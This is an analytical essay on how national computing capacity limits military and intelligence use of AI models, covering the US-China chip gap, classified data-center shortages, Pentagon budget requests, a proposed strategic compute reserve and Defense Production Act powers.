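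RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing. China has not quite matched them; its best models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. That lag is small for a country with perhaps a seventh of the computing.

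One reason is that a developer needs to train a model only once. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations. About 184,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could do that in 90 days at 35 percent utilization. That is about 4 percent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's estimate. Newer models may take much more, and a developer also needs computing for experiments, but a country can concentrate its chips on one project for a few months.

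A follower can also save computing by training on the answers of the leader's stronger model, a form of distillation, or by stealing that model's weights. Neither method provides chips to run the resulting model. A follower with a seventh of the leader's chips could steal the leader's model and have it the next day, but could run only about a seventh as many copies at the same speed.

### Equal copies from unequal totals

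The number of copies a military can run depends on its share of the state's chips as well as the state's total. Suppose state A has 5 million H100-equivalents, state B has 1 million, and both use the same model. If they give equal shares to military work, A can run five times as many military copies as B. If A gives 4 percent and B gives 20 percent, each military has 200,000 H100-equivalents. With the larger model from the earlier illustration and long texts, each H100-equivalent supports 0.8 copies at 50 tokens a second, so both militaries could run 160,000 copies.

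A state with less AI computing than its rival can match the rival's military computing by giving a proportionally larger share of its total to military work. If the United States had seven times China's computing and gave 2 percent of it to military work, China would have to give 14 percent to match it. If the United States had 16 times as much, China would have to give 32 percent.

This would leave B with 800,000 chips for research, training and its economy, against A's 4.8 million. A's advantage in those areas would grow from fivefold to sixfold, and B could end up with weaker models over time.

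Suppose now that B's best model is six months behind A's. If newer models cut the compute needed per task 3-fold a year, B's model needs about 1.7 times as much compute as A's for tasks that both can do. B would have to devote about 35 percent of its chips to finish as many of these tasks as A. Even with all its chips, B could not do the tasks that only A's model can do.

### Why quality and quantity have no fixed exchange rate

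Tests of Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model from July 2026, show how much the number of copies of a weaker model needed to match a stronger one depends on the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes a joint British and American assessment in which Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. If attempts were independent, ten copies of Kimi K3 making one attempt each would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as one copy of a stronger model making a single attempt.

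In a different test, the models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run their own code in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Nothing in that result suggests that running more copies of Kimi K3 would have helped. But the older model may be just as good at sorting routine messages, in which case one copy of it could replace one copy of the newer model.

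Even the ten-for-one figure is uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got weaker results. A state attacking a real network may get fewer than ten attempts.

A six-month lead in models is worth a great deal if A can use it to find and exploit flaws before B has a model that can find them. It is worth less in a long campaign of intelligence analysis, because B could eventually process the same backlog with a similar model if it had enough chips.

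### Power, state direction and open models

China has abundant electricity, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Huawei uses it. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest by AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its computing. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

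Plentiful electricity lets China use inefficient chips, but it does not make up for China's shortage of chips. The electricity would matter more if China solved its memory shortage, or if American companies could get all the chips they wanted and ran short of electricity instead. In May 2026 American companies were still short of chips, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) identified chip production as a binding constraint on their expansion.

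State direction is a more serious advantage for the argument about copies, because it affects how computing is allocated. A government that can order firms to hand over computing could reach B's 20 percent where a more hesitant government would stay at 4 percent. China already has a national program, called East Data, West Computing, that steers where data centers are built. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports a target of 300 exaflops of national capacity by 2025. That target counts 32-bit operations, which language models seldom use, so it is a poor measure of inference capacity. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American observers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. No public data show what share of its AI computing China gives to military work.

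Efficient open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also help a country with few chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run inference for popular models. But the United States can use published models too, and if a new one halves the compute needed per task, the ratio between the two countries' inference capacity stays the same. American infrastructure already runs a lot of these models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread abroad.

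Efficiency helps China more clearly if its military needs only a fixed amount of work done. Running all the workloads in the earlier table on the larger model would take about 295,000 of the illustrative chips, or about 6 percent of 4.6 million. Giving 100,000 staff ten agents each to work on long files would take 1.25 million chips, or 27 percent, which would be a heavy burden but not an impossible one. The American lead in chips would then matter mainly where the two sides compete directly, as in cyber operations, or if useful demand were many times larger than in these examples.

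### Allies and middle powers

Most American allies have little AI computing of their own. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI computing at less than 5 percent. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known clusters in operation.

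Slow construction keeps European states behind the United States. In June 2025 OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first NVIDIA chips. That month the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI computing sites. Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips by December, while construction had not started on any of the European sites a year after the Commission announced its program. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and about 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Germany was the slowest of the ten countries they modelled.

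Renting from American cloud companies is quicker, but it makes an ally dependent on American permission as well as American hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones and switched the models off for everyone, so government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Having chips in London or Canberra would not have preserved their access, because Anthropic controlled the models' weights.

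The order exposed a problem for AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which includes joint work on AI. "Any foreign person" covers British and Australian officers, even those working beside Americans on a shared project. A legal update that Woodward and Rogoyski cite says the department also authorized release to specific trusted partners. But a partner could later lose that permission, and a force that has planned around one model may not be able to replace it during a crisis. Australia has no major public cluster, so it would also have to find somewhere to run the replacement.

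Woodward and Rogoyski consider it unrealistic for most states to train leading models at the leaders' pace. They recommend that these states instead seek sovereignty over inference, which means running models on computing the state controls. They also recommend negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional capacity. Open-weight models suit this approach because nobody can withdraw a model once a state has a copy.

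Many countries could obtain the hardware for a modest service. 1,000 GB300 chips would run 57,500 agents at the agent counts NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or ten for each of 5,750 staff. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need about 2.8 megawatts if half its power reached the chips. The same chips would run fewer agents with Kimi K3, because its 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory at the precision Epoch AI assumed for Kimi K2.6.

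But both of those models are Chinese. An ally that ran one on its own isolated chips could keep its data on site, but it would still have to test whether the model had hidden weaknesses or had learned to answer some questions badly. It would also have to accept the quality gap found in the cyber tests. That gap may be tolerable for translating or sorting documents, but an ally that wants to find the hardest software flaws before an opponent does would still need access to the closed models.

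## Why only part of a state's computing can run classified work

The United States has perhaps 12 million H100-equivalents of AI computing, yet in 2026 its spy agencies reportedly lacked the chips to run the newest versions of ChatGPT on secret material. A country with that much computing can still face such a shortage because a chip can do classified work only if it is in an approved building, on a network cut off from the internet, and maintained by cleared staff. The building must also have enough power and cooling for that type of chip, and the chip must be able to run the model.

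### What a chip needs before it can process secrets

American agencies process their most sensitive intelligence in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), rooms or buildings that a security authority has inspected and accredited. Accreditation covers the construction, locks, alarms and rules of entry, so a cloud company cannot turn an ordinary server hall into a SCIF by changing its software. According to the New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the data centers behind the classified cloud are physically separate from the unclassified ones, and companies cannot quickly upgrade commercial sites to handle classified work.

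Some of the chips in a large data center fail every week, and in a classified facility whoever replaces them needs a security clearance or a cleared escort. The background investigation for a clearance can take months. The developer's engineers who install a model and tune it to the hardware also need a clearance or an escort. A military service that receives its chips before it has cleared technicians may have to leave some of the chips switched off.

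Classified networks never connect to the public internet, and networks for different levels of secrecy are kept separate. This isolation protects the data but prevents the networks from sharing spare chips. Suppose three networks each need 400 chips on a normal day and 1,000 on a busy one, and no two are ever busy on the same day. If they could share chips, they would need 1,800 in total. Because they can't, they need 3,000, of which 1,800 are idle on a normal day. Each network also needs its own copy of every model, and staff have to carry each update across and check it.

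An existing server hall may need a refit before it can run the newest chips. The GB200 and GB300 in the earlier calculations are Nvidia Grace Blackwell "superchips", which join Blackwell accelerators to a conventional processor. A rack of 72 accelerators, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, draws about 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A hall with two megawatts for computing might have been designed for 200 air-cooled racks at 10 kilowatts each. The same power could supply only 20 Grace Blackwell racks, and only after workers had rewired the hall and piped coolant to each rack. Those 20 racks would still do far more AI work than the 200 they replaced, but the hall might have to close during the refit.

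### Why a model may not run on the chips already there

The newest versions of ChatGPT require the Grace Blackwell superchip, according to the New York Times, which gives no technical reason. Memory is a likely reason. The weights of Kimi K2.6, the Chinese model in the earlier calculations, take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves room for about 31 copies with long contexts at 4.5 gigabytes each. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes, enough for almost 2,800 copies, or about 39 per chip compared with 4 on the older server. A model whose weights took up 1.4 terabytes would not fit on the older server. An operator could spread it over three servers, but the links between servers are slower than those inside a rack.

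Number formats can also make it harder to run a model on older chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers, but earlier Nvidia chips cannot. A developer that prepared its weights in that format would have to convert them for older hardware, adjust the software that runs the model, and test the result again.

"Require" may therefore mean that OpenAI had not prepared a version for older chips, or that such a version would have served too few users to be worth preparing. Either way, an agency with thousands of older accelerators could have had no usable capacity for that model and plenty for another. Whether a model runs on older chips depends partly on decisions developers make for commercial customers, who can adopt new chips sooner than a spy agency can.

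### The shortage at the spy agencies

The New York Times reported on May 22, 2026, that the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified cloud networks because they lacked Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud. They had not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could house the new chips, and new models needed more computing than many experts had expected even a year or two before.

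The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly for facilities that could support Grace Blackwell, but Congress still had to agree to it. To get some computing capacity sooner, the administration was reprogramming $800 million, which means moving money that Congress had already provided for other purposes. Even with all the money, the agencies would have faced a significant delay while Amazon and other providers built the data centers.

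Most of these details come from current and former officials whom the newspaper did not name. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the agencies declined to comment. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, refused to discuss the shortfall and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but did not deny it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, spoke on the record about the agencies' need for the best chips and models, but did not describe the shortage. The evidence is enough to conclude that suitable chips were scarce, but it does not show how many the agencies had or how much work went undone.

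Testing a new model takes few chips. At the agent counts NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single rack of 72 GB300s could run about 4,100 agents, enough for a thorough trial. If the agencies struggled even to test ChatGPT, they probably had very few accredited Grace Blackwell chips, and the first rack would have helped them more than the hundredth. The case is therefore strong evidence that a shortage of usable capacity can delay the use of a new model, but it does little to show that the agencies had enough work to fill a large data center.

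The NSA partly got around the problem by using Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, which ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of its technology. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, nevertheless authorized the NSA to keep using the model, according to unnamed officials. They said the two sides were finalizing a classified contract that would leave out the disputed phrase and bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, The Decoder's summary of the Times report, describes using Anthropic's model as supposedly the only short-term fix. The version of the report in The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions another option, doing some of the work on unclassified networks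 at the risk of exposing secrets.

The agencies also needed permission to use a model on the chips they had. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so new chips alone would not have given the NSA access to ChatGPT. *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion piece in The Bulwark, claims that in June the administration made Anthropic withdraw Mythos even from the NSA, whose analysts had been using it to find weaknesses in classified American networks. The Commerce Department issued its order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models the same month. If the claim is right, the NSA lost a model that its existing chips could run, and buying more chips would not have restored access.

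### The roadmap and the $9 billion

On June 5, two weeks after the Times report, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a directive on AI in national security. Section 4(b) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave his science adviser and budget director 90 days to work with the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs on a roadmap for giving every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing. The roadmap was to include high-security AI data centers and a range for testing AI on national security tasks, if Congress provided the money.

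The deadline was September 3, and the White House does not appear to have published a roadmap by late November. This is only weak evidence that officials missed the deadline, because Section 4(b) does not call for publication, whereas two other sections mention publishing the documents they order, and a plan for secret facilities might well be secret.

The directive also addresses delays that come after the chips arrive. It gave officials 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that agencies could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, and to submit standard methods for testing high-security AI systems. It also required them to start exchanges through which agencies could share models and data across separate networks. These exchanges could save agencies from each preparing and approving the same model separately, but they would not let one network use another's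 chips.

The directive provided no money. In his contribution to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen observed that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, and he urged Congress to pay for computing, skilled staff and independent testing.

Congress had not publicly approved the $9 billion by late November. The closest step came in July, when the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would significantly increase funding for access to leading AI models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Such a bill only authorizes spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. Because most of the intelligence budget is classified, Congress could also approve part of the request without announcing it.

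The sum is large even for the spy agencies. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports that Congress gave the National Intelligence Program, which pays for most of their work, $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026. The request equals almost 12 percent of that, while the $800 million equals about 1 percent, which officials could more plausibly take from other programs.

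### The AI Arsenal request

The Pentagon asked for much more in its budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, of which $29.5 billion was for what the department calls the AI Arsenal initiative. DefenseScoop describes this as a plan to buy next-generation AI supercomputers, build up a portfolio of highly secure data centers, and centralize computing for all the armed services. The purchases include graphics processing units, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*. VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem* adds that the data centers would have SCIF accreditation and replace scattered clusters of chips. That would fit the rest of the plan, but the sourcing is weak because this Indonesian report relies on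 the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

The public breakdown explains only $29.5 billion of the $46 billion. Some of the remaining $16.5 billion may be for later years, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* identifies a $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which could be part of the $29.5 billion or additional to it.

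What these sums would buy depends on the chips and the buildings. At the rate Amazon paid for its New Carlisle site:

| Money | Amount | H100-equivalents | Megawatts | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprogrammed for spy agencies | $0.8 billion | 16,000 | 25 | Reportedly under way in May |
| Request for spy agencies | $9 billion | 180,000 | 280 | No public approval |
| AI Arsenal initiative | $29.5 billion | 590,000 | 930 | Not enacted |
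| All government-owned AI infrastructure | $46 billion | 920,000 | 1,450 | Not enacted |

The government would probably get less, because Amazon uses its own chips at New Carlisle, which should cost it less than buying from Nvidia, and because secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones. Still, the whole request would buy the equivalent of nearly 8 percent of the 12 million H100-equivalents in the United States. Even the $800 million would buy many times the computing needed for the hypothetical message screening and follow-up. But giving 100,000 staff ten agents each, running continuously, would take most or all of the AI Arsenal's chips if the agents used the larger model on long files.

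The $46 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Pentagon requested the money as mandatory spending in a separate package, whereas most defense spending is discretionary and Congress decides on it each year in regular spending bills. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the package at $350 billion of a total request of $1.45 trillion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the full $46 billion in the package.

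In June, Senate appropriators already doubted that another defense reconciliation bill would pass, according to Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". By November, Congress had still not advanced the package, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*, which summarizes reporting by Breaking Defense. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

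In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee prepared a draft defense spending bill that moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into regular funding, mostly for programs other than AI computing. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defense program and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, including drones, so the committee cannot have moved even a third of the $46 billion request for AI computing. A smaller amount could still be in the bill's detailed tables or its classified parts.

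The draft was also far from becoming law. The full Senate had not voted on it, and the House had its own version, with new language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases (on the House committee's vote, see Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, Congress had passed no regular spending bills when the fiscal year began, and a stopgap law kept the government running until December 11, largely at the previous year's levels. Stopgap laws generally bar agencies from starting new programs.

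An approved package would not have produced computing quickly either. Congress had also used reconciliation in 2025 to give the Pentagon about $150 billion. Almost a year later, the government had committed only half of that money to contracts and other obligations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Construction would add further delay. The Carnegie paper on allied computing estimated 24 months for an American data center, so a project approved at the start of 2027 would have chips running at the start of 2029.

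By then, if compute per task fell 3-fold a year, the agencies' existing chips could do nine times as many of the same tasks as in early 2027. But the new models would have to run on old chips, and ChatGPT's reported hardware requirement shows that the agencies cannot count on that. Private investment may also expand capacity sooner than congressional funding. Amazon announced in 2025 that it would spend $50 billion upgrading its government cloud, more than the Pentagon's entire AI infrastructure request, though only part of that cloud handles classified work.

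### A strategic reserve of computing

On May 26, four days after the Times report, OpenAI proposed a more lasting remedy in Lehane's letter on "strategic compute" to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. Lehane asked for a supply that would include data centers, energy infrastructure and technical operators as well as chips. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's store of crude oil for supply disruptions, but acknowledged that the two differ.

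Lehane argues that a government must secure computing capacity before it knows exactly which model it will run, because new models arrive faster than new computing. A government that orders chips after it sees a useful model will still be waiting for them when the next model appears. His example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the machine was already in place, the laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 on it for national security research while o3 was still among the leading models.

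OpenAI would profit from the proposal. According to the Times, the lack of Grace Blackwell chips kept OpenAI's newest models off classified networks while a competitor's model ran on older hardware. Public money for new chips would remove that disadvantage. Lehane also uses the letter to promote Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defense program, and gives no size or cost for the reserve. The argument about timing could still be right, and the Times had reported the shortage before OpenAI wrote the letter. But Lehane cites that report, so his letter does not independently confirm the shortage.

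The comparison with oil is weaker than the argument about timing. Oil can be stored for later use, but the work a chip could have done while idle is lost, and Nvidia typically releases a better chip every year. By the company's agent counts, a reserve with 10 megawatts of H200s would run 26,000 agents, while the same power in next-generation GB300s would run 614,000. Even if the difference were only a quarter as large, the older reserve would be a poor use of scarce power in a secure building.

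A reserve of chips that could run 10,000 agents when the government bought it can still run them three years later, even if better chips have appeared, and more efficient models may let it do more. That may be enough for screening messages or translating documents. The greater danger is that the stored chips will not run the model the government wants in a crisis. The spy agencies had this problem in 2026, when their computing was of the wrong generation for ChatGPT, and a reserve filled in 2024 and never updated would have had it too.

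Lehane partly anticipates this by asking for "refreshable" computing and more than one-time funding. Regular replacement makes the reserve expensive. If chips and buildings last four years, one gigawatt at New Carlisle prices costs about $8 billion a year before electricity and staff, nearly as much as the spy agencies' whole request. Replacing everything in the $46 billion plan on the same schedule would cost about $11.5 billion a year. The Pentagon requested the plan's funding as one-time money, which doesn't cover replacing the chips.

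The cost of a reserve is easier to justify if its chips do not stand idle. They could translate old intercepts or test government software on ordinary days and drop that work in a crisis, but agencies that had come to rely on the reserve every day would resist giving it up. The government could also prepare accredited buildings, power connections and cooling pipes in advance, since these take longest to arrange and can outlast several generations of chips. It could fill only part of the space at first and buy the rest of the chips when it knew which model it wanted to run. It would then depend on getting chips quickly in a market that was already short of them in 2026, perhaps by paying Nvidia in advance for priority.

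## How quickly civilian computing could be turned to military use

A government without chips in reserve could use some of those that companies already run. Pruet and colleagues call the delay in switching them to military use Compute Mobilization Latency. For unclassified work it could be a few hours, because the chips often already hold the model the military wants and the operator would only have to put military requests ahead of everyone else's. For classified work it could be months or years, and the legal power to take over the chips would do little to shorten it.

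### What the chips are doing now

AI companies do not publish a full account of how they divide their computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the research money paid for experiments rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The share going to inference has probably grown since then, as OpenAI has gained customers. It also differs between companies, as Amazon's older figure of 90 percent suggests.

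Much civilian computing could stop quickly. Amazon sells spare capacity at a discount on condition that it can reclaim the capacity with two minutes' notice. Engineers can stop a training run and resume it weeks later, losing only the work done since the run's state was last saved. Some customers accept results up to a day late in return for a lower price.

| Use | Time needed to interrupt it | Main obstacle |
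|---|---|---|
| Discounted interruptible capacity | Minutes | Few, since customers have agreed to it |
| Research experiments and training runs | Minutes to hours | Delay to the next model |
| Free chatbots, image and video generation | Hours | Public anger and lost users |
| Paid business services | Hours | Contracts that guarantee capacity |
| Hospitals, emergency services, banks, cyber defense | Hours, but dangerous | Harm to people and essential services |

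Contracts cover a large part of civilian computing capacity. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), the Trump administration noted that a company seeking large-scale computing must often sign a long-term contract with one of the biggest cloud providers.

Essential uses are harder to identify. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, finds that AI agents are handling complex tasks in emergency response, transportation, telecommunications, banking and healthcare. It also counts more than 440 public-sector uses in which a model's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. An operator may not be able to tell a hospital's requests from a student's, particularly if both arrive through another company's software. A government would have to draw up a list of protected users before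 a crisis.

If a government took over civilian computing to run large AI models, the damage would probably be smaller than that of a general cloud failure. According to FPRI, a fault at an Amazon data center in Virginia in October 2025 disrupted banking, logistics and government operations. Most such services run on ordinary servers, which the government would have no reason to take.

### Diverting 5 percent of a 10-gigawatt fleet

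Suppose a country's companies run 10 gigawatts of AI data centers, roughly half of what the United States may have, and the government diverts 5 percent of that capacity to military use. The diverted 500 megawatts would equal five of the illustrative 100-megawatt sites and include about 355,000 chips. Those chips could run about 285,000 copies of the larger model on long files.

The diverted chips would exceed the 295,000 needed to run all the earlier hypothetical workloads on the larger model. They would be too few only if the agents also worked on long files, in which case the chips could support fewer than three agents for each of the 100,000 staff instead of ten.

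The civilian loss depends on whose work stops. If the fleet were divided as OpenAI's spending was in 2024, research and training would use about 7.1 gigawatts, and losing 500 megawatts would cut that by 7 percent. A training run planned for 90 days would take about 97. If inference used 90 percent of the fleet, research and training would have 1 gigawatt and lose half of it. The same run would take 180 days, which could shorten a six-month lead over a rival by three months.

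The government could instead spread the cut over all users. They would lose 5 percent of their computing on average, though they would notice it more at busy hours. If new models reduced the compute needed per task 3-fold a year, civilians could do as many tasks as before after about 17 days. If the government took half the fleet, that recovery would take more than seven months.

The state might be able to use very little of the diverted capacity for classified data. If 25 of the 500 megawatts were in rooms accredited for such data, classified work would get about 18,000 chips. The other 337,000 could be used to search widely used software for flaws, translate foreign broadcasts or plan routine shipments. The premise that a state cannot reassign its capacity quickly is therefore weak for unclassified work but much stronger for classified work.

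### Buying and reserving capacity

Under ordinary procurement law, the military can buy computing from commercial providers. Since December 2022, the Pentagon has had cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program. An order under an existing contract can take days, while a new contract usually takes months. But an ordinary order does not displace other customers, so when chips are scarce the military may have to wait or outbid them.

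It also needs the money. At the rate given earlier, $800 million a year for 100 megawatts, 500 megawatts would cost about $11 million a day, excluding electricity, staff and the seller's profit. The $800 million that the administration was moving to the spy agencies would last about ten weeks. Federal agencies generally cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, so a long crisis would require new funding.

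A contract for reserved capacity removes the wait because the customer pays for the chips whether it uses them or not. For 500 megawatts, that would cost about $4 billion a year. A right of recall could be cheaper. The cloud company would rent the chips to civilians on interruptible terms and hand them to the military at a day's notice. At an assumed tenth of the full cost, this right would cost the military $400 million a year, though a company with a long queue of customers would ask for more.

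Such a contract would have to specify the model and the type of chip, because a model prepared for Nvidia's chips may not run on Google's or Amazon's without weeks of engineering. The two sides would also need to rehearse the transfer, including moving the military's data to the site.

### The Action Plan's call for priority

The administration's AI Action Plan proposes to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The plan only recommends actions and gives the Pentagon no right to anyone's chips. Defense One (2025), which quotes the passage, overstates the plan's effect by describing it as granting the Pentagon this access.

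MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon is supposed to secure priority access through formal agreements with cloud providers and other companies. These agreements could settle in advance who gives up capacity, how soon and at what price, which could save weeks of bargaining in a crisis. The plan also called for security standards for military and intelligence data centers, but the American Security Project found in June 2026 that the government had not yet produced them. Without them, priority access would help mainly with unclassified work.

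### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The US government's strongest existing tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law. Title I allows the President to make companies accept federal contracts for materials and services and perform them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon routinely uses this power to buy weapons and parts by putting a priority rating on an order. A company that receives a rated order must delay unrated orders if it cannot serve everyone.

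Cloud computing is a service, so the government could plausibly place a rated order under the Defense Production Act for the use of 70,000 accelerators for 90 days. Regulations give companies only days to accept or reject a rated order. If funding and a clear specification were ready, the military could have the chips within a few weeks, or sooner if the company cooperated. A company might still go to court over whether the Act covers running AI models, and the case could take longer than filling the order.

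Title I also lets the government allocate a scarce supply among users. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Act requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material, so the President does not need them for each rated order. It is therefore much easier legally to move one military job to the front of Amazon's queue than to ration accelerators across the country.

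The Act does not allow the government to seize a data center. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A rated order does not pay for the computing or make a building secure enough for classified work. However, a separate section shields companies from damages if obeying an order under the Act makes them break a contract with another customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists that section among the few that do not expire.

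A recent use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) shows that it cannot raise output in an industry with no spare capacity. In October 2026 the administration announced $150 million in DPA funding to raise American fuel production. Tom Kloza, an energy adviser quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, said production could not rise "regardless of political will" because refineries had no slack. A priority order for computing could take effect sooner, since the chips exist and much of their present work can wait. Once every chip was doing urgent work, however, the government would have no spare computing capacity to redirect.

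### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended them to September 30, 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (August 2026) moved the date to December 11, 2026. The Senate version of the stopgap funding law printed in the Congressional Record includes a division of that name. President Trump signed the law on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. He invoked the Defense Production Act again on October 22, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

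By December 3, Congress had not decided what would happen after December 11. The White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap law, to run until March 31, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Such a law could also extend the DPA, but only if Congress included an extension.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts they had already awarded. The Pentagon could therefore prepare for a lapse by signing a rated cloud contract in advance and ordering computing under it only when needed.

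Congress may also narrow the law. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A President could probably satisfy that limit in a major war by declaring a national emergency, so the bill's time limit might matter more. Under the draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the government could control the general civilian distribution of a material for one year, plus up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that the extension was essential. A program to ration chips could therefore last only about 18 months.

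### Rationing steel, copper and aluminum

Priority orders work well when they cover a small part of the supply. Early in the Second World War, American agencies gave top ratings to more orders than the available metal could fill. A factory could hold a top-priority order for steel and still receive no steel, because every customer ahead of it had the same rating.

In November 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, announced the Controlled Materials Plan. The military services and other agencies estimated how much steel, copper and aluminum their programs needed. The board compared the totals with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity for the next quarter. The agencies divided their shares among their main contractors, who passed some on to their suppliers. An agency that wanted more tanks than its steel allowed had to cut something else or persuade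 the board to raise its share.

The plan took full effect in July 1943, eight months after the announcement. A similar system for AI would give the Army, the spy agencies, hospitals and laboratories fixed numbers of accelerator-hours instead of letting each mark its own work urgent. It would also put one board in charge of allocating computing.

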